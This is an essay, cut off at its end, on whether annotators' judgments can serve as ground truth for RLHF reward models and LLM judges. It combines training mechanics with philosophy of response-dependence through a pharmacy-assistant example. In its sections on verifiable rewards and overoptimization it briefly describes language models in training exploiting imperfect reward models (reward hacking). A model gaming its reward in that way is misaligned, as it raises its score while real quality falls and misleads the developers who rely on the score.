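# Whether human feedback can serve as ground truth for reward models and LLM judges

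## What it means to treat human feedback as ground truth

Human feedback consists of people's judgments of an AI system's outputs, such as which of two answers is better, how many points out of five an answer deserves, or whether a reply is safe to send. Developers use these judgments to train language models toward outputs that people favor, and to check automatic grading tools by counting how often the tools agree with people. In both cases the judgments serve as ground truth, the machine-learning term for labels that developers treat as correct when they train or score a model. The people who supply the labels, whether crowdworkers, users or experts, are called annotators.

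A label becomes ground truth when a developer decides to count every departure from it as an error. That decision can be sound or unsound. Suppose a pharmacy chain is building an assistant for its website. A customer asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets, and the assistant drafts two answers. In Answer A, which is short and warm, the assistant says that ibuprofen is fine for a headache and should be taken with food. In Answer B, which is longer and contains some jargon, the assistant explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, make several common blood pressure drugs less effective and, when taken with some of them, harm the kidneys. The assistant then asks which tablets the customer takes. The chain shows both answers to annotators, and most prefer A.

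### How comparisons become a training target

The standard way to train on such choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores each answer with a single number. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established this approach, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

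Annotators mostly compare answers, since telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. A typical form offers five options, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Some early projects used eight options, which rules out ties. Most developers then keep only which answer was preferred, not how strongly. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of feedback types, describes this binary label as the most common form in RLHF, but ambiguous when the answers differ in facts, style and safety at once. In the pharmacy case, the stored record is just "A beat B", so a later reader can't tell whether the annotator preferred A because it was brief or because they believed its medical claims.

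Developers usually fit the reward model with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden strength, a positive number, and that A wins a comparison with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths added together. Write each strength as e raised to the power of the answer's reward r, divide top and bottom by A's strength, and the formula becomes:

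P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

This is the logistic function of the reward difference. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%, 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%. Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change the result, so a reward of 4.2 has no meaning by itself, and a high reward can belong to the better of two dangerous answers. The labels have the same limitation. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just the best of those on the screen, and sometimes all of them are wrong.

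Fitting the model means adjusting it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the model scores A one point above B, the penalty is 0.31 when the annotator chose A and 1.31 when the annotator chose B. When 73 of 100 annotators choose A, the total penalty is lowest at a difference of almost exactly 1, so a well-fitted model reproduces the split. When all 100 choose A, a wider gap always lowers the penalty a little more, and only practical limits keep the gap from growing (developers commonly make a single pass over the data). The calculation uses only the annotators' choices, not whether the answers are correct. If A is wrong about ibuprofen and the annotators favor it anyway, a reward model that prefers B gets a larger penalty than one that prefers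 A.

In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from the starting model, to reduce overoptimization, in which training too hard against an imperfect score raises the score while real quality falls.

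### How agreement becomes a yardstick

The second use of human feedback concerns LLM judges, which are language models that developers prompt or train to grade the outputs of AI systems. Lambert reproduces an influential early prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench. The judge receives a question and two answers, and must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must not favor an answer for its length or position, and it must return a verdict of A, B or tie. That single verdict combines accuracy and creativity, much as an annotator's choice does.

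To test whether a judge is reliable, developers ask people to grade a sample of the same outputs and count how often the judge agrees with them. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) reports such a test on SEAHORSE, a dataset of more than 100,000 human judgments about summaries. Gehrmann gave several language models the annotators' instructions and asked whether each summary was attributable to its source article. The models matched the human labels in 70% to 74% of cases and did worse than a dedicated model trained on SEAHORSE. An agreement rate counts every mismatch as the judge's error and can't show how many are due to faulty labels, though Gehrmann lists annotation artifacts among the possible explanations.

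Gehrmann argued in October 2025 that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job. Both score the quality of generated text. Developers use the reward model's score to train a model and the metric's score to find its weaknesses. Yet researchers in the two fields rarely cite each other, with cross-field citations making up fewer than 10% of the total. To show what researchers miss by working separately, Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric, on a reward-model test where the task is to pick which of two translations human raters had scored higher. On the hard English-to-Chinese pairs, it picked correctly 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. It did much worse than GPT-4o on translations into English, so older metrics aren't better in general. But the test does show how easily a tool from one field can be used in the other, since both use human ratings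 as the correct answers.

Gehrmann does not go so far as to merge metrics and reward models. A metric usually measures one narrow quality, whereas a reward model has to score many kinds of task under one organization's policies. Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is another reason to keep the tool that trains a model separate from the tool that tests it.

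But human feedback can serve as ground truth either for both reward models and LLM judges or for neither. Suppose the pharmacy chain trains its reward model on annotators who favor answer A, and then approves an LLM judge because it agrees with those same annotators. The judge will give the finished assistant high scores for the fault that training introduced. The link can be even more direct, since many developers now use LLM judges to produce the preference data. Either tool can be called an "automatic grader."

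### Tasks with an outside check

Some tasks don't need an annotator to judge whether the output succeeded. If a user wants a function that sorts a list, a unit test can run the function and compare the result with the expected one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning for language models, calls rewards of this kind verifiable and recommends them wherever a task allows. The test returns the same score every time, takes very little compute, and lets developers work out what they are training the model to do. A learned reward model is an approximation, and the language model in training can find outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

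Checkable rewards are also imperfect. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the reward for a mathematics problem typically has one part that checks the answer's format and another that checks whether it matches the known solution. Because correct answers can take many equivalent forms, and a proof has no single form to match, the paper classes rule-based rewards as proxies, alongside reward models and LLM judges. Similarly, a unit test passes any function that handles the inputs its writer thought of. With a unit test, however, unlike with human feedback, a programmer who doubts the result can run the function on other inputs and check the output without relying on anyone's opinion of the code.

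Part of the pharmacy case could be checked the same way. A program could look up ibuprofen and the customer's tablets in a database of drug interactions and mark down any answer that omits a listed risk. The interaction is a medical fact whether or not there is an easy way to check it. A program would find it harder to judge whether answer B is too long for a worried customer. *What Broke & Why* concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked automatically, and developers fall back on learned rewards for it.

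### How current training combines the sources

Training in 2026 draws on human preferences, checkable rewards and rubrics, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discusses together. A rubric is a written list of criteria for a good answer. An LLM judge typically scores the answer on each criterion. In the basic version that Shan and Shao describe in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the reward is the weighted sum of those scores.

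Suppose the pharmacy chain writes three criteria: the answer names the interaction risk (weight 5), it asks which tablets the customer takes (3), and it uses plain language (2). Answer B meets the first two and earns 8; answer A meets only the third and earns 2. With weights of 1, 1 and 8, the totals swap. Rubrics improve on an unexplained click by making the standard visible, but somebody still has to choose the criteria and weights, and the rubric itself can't be used to verify that choice.

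Developers mix the sources because each covers a gap in another. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), preference-trained reward models apply almost anywhere but are hard to inspect, while checkable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a program can verify. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model family, simple rules and test cases reward the tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, the developers dropped the conventional reward model, which outputs a single score, and trained the language model itself to grade answers under rubrics, using what they describe as a minimal set of human annotations. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rule-based rewards with two kinds of learned grader and adds answers by human experts as examples of style.

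Lambert says the amount of human preference data used in the latest models is not public. If the DeepSeek recipe is typical, the amount is falling. The remaining labels are hardly less important, because a small set of them now shapes a grader that scores everything else.

### Reliability, validity and calibration

Three terms from the study of measurement help in judging whether labels deserve the role that developers give them.

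Reliability is how closely repeated or parallel measurements agree. A bathroom scale is reliable if it shows the same weight when someone steps on it three times in a row.

Validity is how well a measurement captures the property it is meant to measure. Counting the books in a person's house is a poor way to measure how much they read, because people inherit books, borrow them and buy them for show. Two visitors who count the same shelves will still get the same number, so a measurement can have high reliability and low validity.

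Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it rains on about 80 of them.

Gehrmann's SEAHORSE test illustrates the first two. Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, gave the same verdict 89% of the time, while the human annotators agreed with one another 73% of the time. Gehrmann takes the 89% agreement as a sign that the models rely on similar features of the text, but those may or may not be the features that make a summary faithful to its source.

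If a reward model that uses the Bradley-Terry formula is calibrated, annotators should prefer the higher-scoring answer in 73% of new pairs whose rewards differ by 1. Popular reward model benchmarks report only how often the model ranks the best answer first, so Gehrmann warns that they can miss calibration faults. Even a perfectly calibrated model would predict only how often annotators choose answer A, and its predictions would contain no information about how ibuprofen affects the customer's blood pressure.

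### Four grades for one answer

The pharmacy chain can ask for more than an overall preference. Suppose it has annotators grade each answer on four properties:

- **Factual correctness:** whether the statements about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets are true.
- **Clarity:** whether a customer without medical training can follow the answer.
- **Appropriateness:** whether a pharmacy's assistant should say this to a customer whose prescriptions it does not know.
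- **User preference:** which answer the customer would rather receive.

The same answer can get a good grade on one criterion and a bad grade on another. Answer A is easy to follow and pleasant to receive, but its medical information is wrong. The grades also differ in what a human label could be evidence of. Lambert contrasts two short poems about an optimistic goldfish with the question of who is president of the United States. The question has a right answer regardless of what a panel thinks, but it is unclear what besides readers' opinions could be used to judge the poems.

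Now suppose that a hundred annotators, all customers of the chain, give answer A full marks on every property. They are all mistaken about factual correctness, which depends on what the drug does in the body. If they understood both answers and really do prefer A, it is hard to see how they could be wrong about user preference. Clarity and appropriateness are less obvious. For these, the answer depends on whether the property is response-dependent, meaning that a thing has it because of how suitable people would respond to it under suitable conditions. So before the chain trains or tests anything on the four grades, it needs to decide for each one what, if anything, would make a unanimous set of labels wrong.

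## Deciding whether the graded property depends on human responses

Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro* contains an early version of the pharmacy chain's problem. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love every pious act and no others. Euthyphro thinks the gods' love makes an act pious, while Socrates thinks they love it because it is already pious. The same question arises about whether annotators approve of an answer because it is good or their approval makes it good.

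Counting agreements can't settle whether the graded property depends on human responses. Suppose a panel approves of every good answer and no bad ones. The panel may be accurately detecting a quality that the answers have independently of its approval, in which case someone could in principle check its judgments against that quality. Or its approval may be what makes the answers good, in which case there is nothing further to check its judgments against. The agreement data would look the same in both cases. The philosopher Crispin Wright calls this the Euthyphro contrast, and says that judgments "track" the property in the first case and "determine" it in the second. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* sets out his method for deciding which case applies.

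### Johnston's definition

Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989, according to Pettit's *Response-Dependence Theories* (2005). In the version Johnston gave in 1998, a property F is response-dependent if a certain statement about it is necessarily true and people can know it a priori, meaning by reflecting on the concept and without observing anything. The statement is a biconditional, with a double arrow for "if and only if":

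x is F ↔ x is disposed to produce response R, directed at x, in every actual or possible subject S under conditions C

The word "disposed" lets a thing keep the property when nobody is responding to it. Sugar in a sealed jar is sweet, and an answer can be clear even if no customer has opened it. The word also allows for mistaken responses, since someone with a heavy cold may find that even sugar doesn't taste sweet.

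The rest of a response-dependent account depends on how a theorist specifies the subjects (S), their response (R) and the conditions (C). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence* gives a deliberately absurd example in which an act's wrongness depends on whether it would make J. Edgar Hoover snicker early in the morning. Vallentyne's *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) adds that people must respond to the thing itself, not at random or to their surroundings. An annotator who always picks the answer on the left does not meet this requirement.

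The choice of response, R, matters as much as the choice of people. Johnston's definition allows any response, including a sensation or a feeling. Wright uses judgments, because nausea or amusement is too crude a response to settle questions about morality or meaning. A rating form also collects judgments, but the developer who designed it may care about a different response, such as the reader's understanding of the answer.

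### The chameleon problem

Wright's starting point is a simple equation: x is F if and only if S judges that x is F under suitable conditions. Johnston found a difficulty with equations like this one. Suppose a chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room, and its skin is red. To judge its color properly, someone has to turn on the light, and the light makes the chameleon turn green to match the carpet. Here is the equation for this animal, written out in full:

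The chameleon is red ↔ (if conditions are suitable, S judges that it is red)

While the room is dark, the left side is true, but the right side is false because S would judge the chameleon to be green if the light were on. The equation fails because creating the right conditions for judging changes the thing that S is supposed to judge. This failure doesn't bear on whether colors depend on judgments.

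Wright's solution is to move the conditions to the front:

If conditions are suitable, then (x is F ↔ S judges that x is F)

With the light on, the chameleon is green and S judges it to be green, so the two sides of this provisional equation match. With the light off, the equation has no consequences, so it doesn't imply that a judgment made in the dark is right or that it is wrong.

That limit matters for human feedback because an annotator who skims answer B for ten seconds on a phone is judging under poor conditions. Using the label therefore requires a separate reason to think the annotator would have said the same after reading properly. The problem is larger for reward models, because nearly all their scores are for answers that no person has judged under any conditions.

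An annotation task can change what it is meant to record. A customer who has to compare two answers line by line may form a preference that they didn't have before. They may also report a preference without having one, which survey researchers call a non-attitude.

### Wright's four conditions

A provisional equation can be true whether judgments determine the property or merely detect it perfectly. Wright therefore sets four conditions that an equation must meet before anyone can conclude that judgments determine the property. He first applies them to color, where the suitable conditions for judging are ordinary. The surface is in full view, fairly still and not too far away, in the light of a cloudy summer noon. The observer has normal eyesight, pays attention, understands the color word and has no doubt that all these conditions hold.

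The a priority condition requires that anyone who has the concept can know the equation by reflection. Color meets this condition because people who understand "red" already know that red things look red to normal observers in good light, although they still have to look at a particular apple to learn its color. Shape fails the condition. People judge squareness by eye, but a square is also defined as having four equal sides and four right angles, which anyone can check with a ruler and a protractor. If the measurements contradict how the shape looks, people trust the measurements. In Wright's phrase, "operational criteria dominate the visual." Careful looking usually agrees with careful measuring, but people could learn that only from experience.

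The substantiality condition requires "suitable" to mean more than "whatever it takes to be right." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a shape is circular if and only if perfect circularity trackers would believe it to be circular in perfect circularity-tracking conditions. That is true, but one could write a similar sentence for any property, so it can't show that circles depend on anyone's beliefs. Vallentyne makes the same point about squares and suggests admitting only beings that actually exist. Wright avoids the problem by choosing statistically normal observers and lighting instead of ideal ones.

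The independence condition requires that the suitable conditions for judging a property not presuppose facts about that property. One good look is usually enough to judge an object's color. Judging its shape takes several, because a square tabletop looks like a trapezoid from most chairs. But several looks help only if the shape stays the same between them, which is already a fact about its shape. Wright considers placing many observers around the object at the same moment. This might satisfy the independence condition, but a ruler measurement would still take precedence over their judgments.

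The extremal condition rules out equations that meet the other three conditions for some reason other than that judgments determine the property. Wright's example is pain. People who have the concept of pain are in pain if and only if they judge that they are, and this equation meets the other three conditions because people are directly aware of their own pain. The pain would exist without the judgment, so pain is not judgment-dependent. In Wright's view, color meets all four conditions.

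### Applying the test to the pharmacy answers

Wright applied the test to color, shape, pain, intention and morality. The verdicts below on the pharmacy chain's four properties extend his method to a case he didn't discuss, and he might dispute some of them.

Factual correctness, like shape, is response-independent. For example, nobody can know by reflection that even attentive annotators' judgments about whether ibuprofen can raise blood pressure will match what monitors record in a clinical trial. When the two conflict, the trial overrides the judgment. A defender of the chain could try to save the equation by counting only people who know what the drug does as suitable judges. But choosing those judges would require facts about the drug, which violates the independence condition. Even the best pharmacist's label is therefore only evidence of whether the claim is correct.

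User preference is the most clearly response-dependent of the four properties, since an answer can only be preferred if somebody prefers it. The relevant response is the preference itself, which a customer's click reports but doesn't necessarily determine. If preferences are like pains, they exist whether or not anyone reports them.

Another possibility comes from Wright's account of intention, in which a person's own judgment settles what they intend unless evidence defeats it. People usually know what they intend without looking for evidence, unless they are deceiving themselves. Adding "the person is not self-deceived" to the suitable conditions would rule out every way of being wrong and so violate substantiality. Wright instead presumes that people are not deceiving themselves until their conduct suggests otherwise. Reports of preference could work similarly. If a customer picks A but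 then asks for answers like B on ten later visits, the chain has reason to doubt the original click. Only the customer has this default authority, because a pharmacist who labels which answer customers will prefer is making a prediction, which can be false.

Clarity depends on what people understand, not on how clear they say a text is. It fits Johnston's definition, with understanding as the human response, but it fails Wright's test because readers can believe they have understood a text when they haven't. For example, some readers who gave an answer five points for clarity will get it wrong when asked whether they should take ibuprofen before checking with a pharmacist. Their answers to that question override their ratings, which record only their opinions of their own understanding.

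Appropriateness is harder, because its definition contains the word "should." Whether the chain's assistant should reassure a customer without knowing their prescriptions depends partly on facts about drugs and customers, and partly on how much risk is acceptable for the sake of a short, friendly reply.

### Why moral judgment fails the test

Wright tests moral judgment with the claim that Jones's remark was culpably insensitive. A suitable judge would have to examine Jones's motives and the consequences Jones could foresee, make no errors of logic or nonmoral fact, consider everything morally relevant and pay full attention. But a callous person might do all of this and see nothing wrong with the remark. Wright therefore adds that the judge must be morally suitable, with the right principles or sensibilities.

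With that addition, the equation fails the independence condition, because deciding who is morally suitable requires already knowing something about which remarks are culpably insensitive. It also fails the substantiality condition, because a judge defined as having the right principles can hardly get the answer wrong. With color, by contrast, an optician can find out whether someone has normal eyesight without knowing the color of the object being judged.

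Wright thinks moral properties are like neither colors nor shapes. An object's shape is connected to its size, motion and solidity, and evolution helps explain why people see shapes accurately, but he knows of no comparable account of how people detect moral facts. He also thinks that comparing moral properties to colors encourages misplaced confidence that morality is objective. His argument rules out one way of making moral truth depend on judgment, but it leaves open whether some other account could explain how a whole society can be wrong.

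Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, raises a similar circularity problem for theories on which emotions or desires determine moral truth. These theories assume that people in ideal conditions would respond alike. But a committed defender of animal rights and a contented meat-eater could both know all the facts about painless slaughter and still respond differently, because their earlier moral commitments shape their responses. Koons calls the belief in responses free of such influence "the myth of the innocent disposition." Requiring ideal judges to have the correct commitments would be circular, and removing all their commitments would leave their responses too crude to settle much.

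Wright doesn't discuss whether appropriateness is partly a moral matter, but it plausibly is, and if so, the chain faces the same circularity. Pharmacists who believe an assistant should never reassure a customer without seeing the prescriptions will all reject answer A, while customer service managers who fear frightening people away may all approve it. By choosing between these panels, the chain already takes a position on what is appropriate, and the panel's agreement can't show that the position is right.

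### Hume's true judges

Philosophers of art have dealt with this circle for longer. In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), David Hume held that beauty exists in the mind of the person contemplating a thing, but he thought it absurd to rank the minor poet Ogilby as Milton's equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* calls this position subjectivism without relativism, since taste rests on feeling but some people's taste is better than others'. Hume's standard is the joint verdict of "true judges," who have delicate taste, practice, experience in comparing works, good sense and freedom from prejudice.

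The objection is that Hume defines good art as whatever true judges approve of, and true judges as people who approve of good art. *Not Circular* (Windsor, 2023) examines several replies. Peter Kivy argued that most of the five qualities of a true judge can be recognized without first knowing which art is good. Good sense and freedom from prejudice show up in other parts of life, and Kivy thought that people with delicate taste could be found among those who feel emotions strongly. Windsor accepts this argument for good sense and freedom from prejudice, but not for delicacy. Hume recommended refined taste as a remedy for people whose emotions are too strong, which suggests that strong emotions and delicate taste often don't occur together.

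Jeffrey Wieand replied that the circle affects only our knowledge, since true judges might make some works beautiful even if nobody could identify the judges. Windsor objects that such a standard would be useless in practice, and that Hume would have no reason to believe it existed. James Noxon accepted the circle as a description of history, in which connoisseurs preserve great works and earn their reputations by appreciating them. But Hume wanted to justify the claim that some taste is better, which history alone can't do.

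Windsor's own solution relies on works of art that have pleased audiences in many countries over many centuries, which people have identified without the judges' help. Critics can derive rough rules from these works about which qualities please, and then use the rules to test whether a particular person notices those qualities when they are faint or mixed with others.

The role of Hume's rules of art is clearest in a story he took from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an iron key on a leather strap. As Windsor notes, the key proves what was in the wine, but it doesn't connect the taste of iron with a verdict on how good the wine is. The rules are supposed to make that connection.

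The pharmacy chain can check facts against an answer key, but it may lack rules for judging whether an answer is acceptable. If an annotator notices that answer A omits a risk to the kidneys, the chain can use a drug database to confirm the risk, but not to establish that the omission makes the answer unfit to send. Records of past conversations and what customers did next would help the chain identify annotators who foresee harm, though somebody would still have to decide how much harm is too much.

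Windsor admits that the test of time is unreliable. Caravaggio, for example, fell out of favor in the mid-17th century and regained his reputation only in the early 20th. Windsor's reply answers the charge of circular definition, but it is still hard to say why Hume's five qualities are the right ones. Critics may sometimes need courage to defend an unpopular work, and people may appreciate some dance music best when intoxicated.

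### Three accounts of what responses do

Philosophers who accept that a property depends on responses still disagree about how. On Johnston's dispositional account, redness is the disposition to look red. But people say that an apple looks red because it is red, meaning that its redness causes the look. If redness is only the disposition to look red, this explanation risks being empty, like saying that a pill puts people to sleep because it is sleep-inducing. Johnston himself concluded from this that few ordinary concepts fit the dispositional account, though philosophers still dispute his argument.

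Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit avoid the problem by using people's responses to explain how a word came to refer to a property, while allowing the property itself to be entirely physical. "Red" might refer to a particular way in which surfaces reflect light, because that property produces the appearances people rely on when they learn the word. Speakers want to talk about a shared feature of things, so when their impressions conflict, they discount some as products of bad light or bad eyesight. The physical property can then cause things to look red without circularity. But Jackson and Pettit concede that the process can fail, because observers may not converge on a single property.

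On this account, "clear" in the chain's example would refer to whatever features of a text help customers follow it, perhaps short sentences, common words and the main warning at the start. A program could in principle measure those features once people's responses had identified them. But if different customers need quite different features, "clear" may not refer to any one property, in which case a single clarity score would not measure anything.

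Ásta's account gives people's attitudes a more direct role. A property is conferred if a thing has it in virtue of some attitude of the people concerned. Vaidya and Wallner (2024) give the example of a baseball umpire in *Conferralism*. If the umpire calls a pitch a strike, it is a strike, even if the ball missed the strike zone and everyone else saw it miss. The umpire can still be wrong about the ball's path, which is the base property that the call is supposed to track. Some conferred properties have no base property. Money is valuable because it is money, so its value can't be what people were tracking when they made it money. Ásta (2010) argues in *Siding with Euthyphro* that, given certain assumptions, showing that a concept is response-dependent can support the claim that the property is conferred.

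A full description of a conferred property includes who confers it, by what attitude or act, under what conditions, and what base property, if any, they are trying to track. The pharmacy chain might let its safety pharmacist confer the status "approved for release" on an answer by signing a form after a review. The base property would be the answer's safety. If the pharmacist signs the form for answer A by mistake, A is approved even though it is unsafe.

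The stored record "A beat B" is also a conferred status. The annotator's click makes A the winner, so the annotator can't be wrong that A won, though they can be wrong about the base property they were trying to judge. Developers who treat the record as a fact about quality give the annotator an authority over that property that the annotator doesn't have.

Causing a response is also different from deserving it. Answer A's warm tone might cause customers to trust the answer without making it worthy of trust. Smith (2024), in *On the Metaphysics of Relation-Response Properties*, argues that words such as "blameworthy" and "trustworthy" mean being worthy of a response, and that philosophers should distinguish this property from the facts that make a thing worthy of the response. Acting wrongly out of ill will may make someone blameworthy, but it isn't what being blameworthy is. Similarly, a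 rubric item such as "names the interaction risk" describes a reason to trust an answer rather than the trustworthiness itself. Listing such reasons doesn't explain why they are the right ones, which Smith, following Gideon Rosen, treats as a separate question.

### If everyone's responses change

Simon Blackburn objects to the comparison between morality and color. If everybody came to think it permissible to mistreat animals, he argues, that wouldn't make it permissible; "it just means that everybody has deteriorated." *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* draws the same contrast with taste. If human taste were different, brownies would not be sweet, but torturing people for pleasure would still be wrong. The paper cites research in which children accepted that a boy could wear a dress to school if the teacher allowed it, but denied that a teacher's permission made it acceptable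 to hit another child.

The usual reply fixes the standard to people as they actually are, which philosophers call rigidifying the standard. For Peter Railton, a thing is red if it would look red to normal humans, as they actually are, in actual normal circumstances. Wright likewise holds that colors need not have been different if everyone had been color-blind, because the judgments that count are those of actual normal observers. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 2009, a reprint of a 1989 paper) defines a value roughly as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. If people had been disposed to value "seasickness and petty sleaze," a rigidified version of this definition would still not count those as values.

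Lewis himself thought that rigidifying made the worry harder to express without removing it. Koons adds that actual people differ, so the standard may give no single answer even when nobody's responses change. Vallentyne argues that a rigid account is a form of objectivism. If the standard is one set of responders at one time in one world, "wrong" refers to whatever feature of actions makes those responders disapprove, and an action can have that feature whatever anyone else feels about it. He compares the word "water," which people first used for the stuff in rivers, but which still refers to H2O when we talk about a world where something else fills the rivers.

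Even if a standard stays the same when responses change, the Euthyphro question remains. Berker (2020), in *Quasi-Dependence*, criticizes expressivists, who hold that moral claims express attitudes, for confusing dependence with covariation, in which two things would change together. A rigid standard removes the covariation, but a philosopher who adopts it can still hold that actual people's responses make the thing good. *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* suggests a position in between, on which moral properties are "response-enabled." On this view, the facts that make an act wrong include nothing about human emotions, but they form no natural group, and it takes an emotional response to single them out.

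None of these philosophers discusses changes caused by AI, but their views can be extended to cover them. The color-blind people in the example are merely possible, whereas if AI systems change what customers like or understand, the changed customers will be actual people. "People as they actually are" could then mean the customers of 2026 or those of 2028. A rigid standard therefore has to specify a time as well as a world, as Vallentyne's definition does.

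Suppose that two years of very short replies leave most customers unable to follow answer B, which they could follow in 2026. The accounts then give different results:

| What clarity is | Is B still clear in 2028? | How to read the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| A disposition to be understood by customers at the time | No | They are current, and the 2026 labels are out of date |
| A disposition to be understood by the customers of 2026 | Yes | They record a decline in readers, not in the text |
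| The features of text that "clear" referred to in 2026 | Yes, because the text is the same | Readers have changed, or the word now refers to something else |
| A status that the chain's panel confers | Only if the current panel says so | They settle the status but may be wrong about the text |

When grading clarity, the chain has good reason to rely on whoever its customers are at the time, because they are the people who need to understand the answer. An answer that only readers in 2026 could understand is of little use to a customer taking ibuprofen in 2028. Appropriateness is closer to Blackburn's case. Customers may stop objecting to an assistant that reassures them without asking about their tablets once they get used to it, but the risk to their kidneys will be the same.

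When the graded property is user preference, the correct grade is whatever users prefer now. But if the assistant taught customers to like short answers, rising preference scores partly measure its effect on them. The scores may accurately reflect current preferences and still be poor evidence that the assistant is serving customers better than it did in 2026. How ibuprofen affects blood pressure does not depend on what users prefer or how their preferences have changed.

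### Which errors remain possible

People can still be objectively wrong about a response-dependent property. As Vallentyne notes, actual people may not meet the conditions in the property's definition, so their responses can be wrong "both individually and collectively." Wright similarly argues that color's dependence on human judgment doesn't make every color judgment correct, because good light and normal eyesight are objective matters that someone else can check.

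The error is a mismatch between the response someone gives and the response that suitable people would give under suitable conditions. Suppose the rating page cut off the last two lines of answer B, where the assistant explained the jargon, and all hundred annotators called the answer unclear. They could all be wrong, however confident they were, even though clarity depends on readers. The chain could discover the mistake by showing the full answer to similar customers and testing what they understood.

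On an account like Johnston's, suitable people who respond in the specified way under the specified conditions can't all be wrong about the property. If every suitable customer reads all of answer B at leisure and can't follow it, nobody can sensibly claim that it was clear to them. But the same customers could all be wrong about ibuprofen, however suitable they were and however good the conditions.

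Suitable people may also disagree. Vallentyne considers a theory on which an action is wrong if everyone in the relevant group would disapprove of it, permissible if everyone would approve, and neither if the group is split. He thinks a few split cases are tolerable, though they depart from common sense, but that a theory with too many of them is implausible. If half of the suitable customers can follow answer B and half can't, the chain could say that B is clear to some customers and unclear to others. A majority label would hide that split by calling B either clear or unclear, and neither is true for customers as a whole.

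## Deciding what the annotators' answers are for

Suppose ten annotators read answer A, in which the pharmacy assistant says that ibuprofen is fine for a headache. Six call the answer harmful and four do not. The chain can't turn those ten responses into a label until it knows why it asked these people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They can supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have the authority to decide how the system should behave because they represent the public.

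The purpose of the annotators' answers matters most when the designers disagree with them. Designers who use annotators to extend their own judgment have no reason to defer to them, since the aim was to reproduce the designers' opinion. Designers who use the answers as evidence would be irrational to ignore them, just as it would be irrational for a doctor to ignore a lab result that conflicts with a first impression. Designers who have given annotators the authority to decide have a reason to follow their decision even if they still disagree with it.

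### What each role requires

Coyne works out what each role implies for recruiting annotators, wording the question, checking the answers and combining them. Applied to answer A, the implications are roughly these:

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check | How to combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Does this answer break company policy?" | Compare with the designers' labels, or between annotators | One yes-or-no label |
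| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge, such as pharmacists | "Given what you know, could this answer lead to harm?" | Compare between annotators | Usually one yes-or-no label |
| Evidence about community opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Do you find this harmful?" or "Would most customers?" | Avoid both comparisons | The share who say yes |
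| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | "Should the assistant be allowed to say this?" | Avoid both comparisons | A fair procedure, often majority rule |

Agreement between annotators is a good sign only when they are all trying to match the same answer, such as the designers' opinion or a fact about kidneys. A sample of the public has no such answer to match. If the chain dropped customers who disagreed with the rest, its estimate of customer opinion would get worse. If those customers had the authority to decide, dropping them would take away their vote because of how they voted.

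Whether and why annotators need to be representative also depends on what their answers are for. An estimate of a population's opinion needs each group in its true proportion, and a panel with authority gets its legitimacy from being representative. When the answers are used to learn facts about harm, Coyne thinks variety matters more than proportion, because people often notice dangers that others in a different situation would miss. A team that only wants annotators to apply the team's own judgment to more cases needs neither variety nor proportion.

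Small changes in wording can change what a label measures. If six of ten customers say they object, 60% is an estimate of the share of all customers who object. If the question is instead whether most customers would object, six yeses out of ten mean only that six people expect a majority to object. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that annotators label the same things differently when asked a factual question than when asked whether something breaks a rule. The chain therefore can't ask whether an answer omits a drug interaction and assume that a "yes" also means the answer violates the chain's safety policy.

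*BeaverTails* (2023), which collected safety labels from 70 crowdworkers, is an example of checking labels under the extension role. Early disagreements were about whether an incorrect answer counts as harmful and how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control. Reviewers checked the labels against the research team's standards, and agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months. The increase is good evidence that the workers learned the team's standard, but not that the standard was right.

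### Six votes to four

If the annotators are extending the designers' judgment, the designers may overrule them. They can read answer A and label it harmless, even if all ten annotators disagree. The six votes would still be a useful sign that the instructions were unclear.

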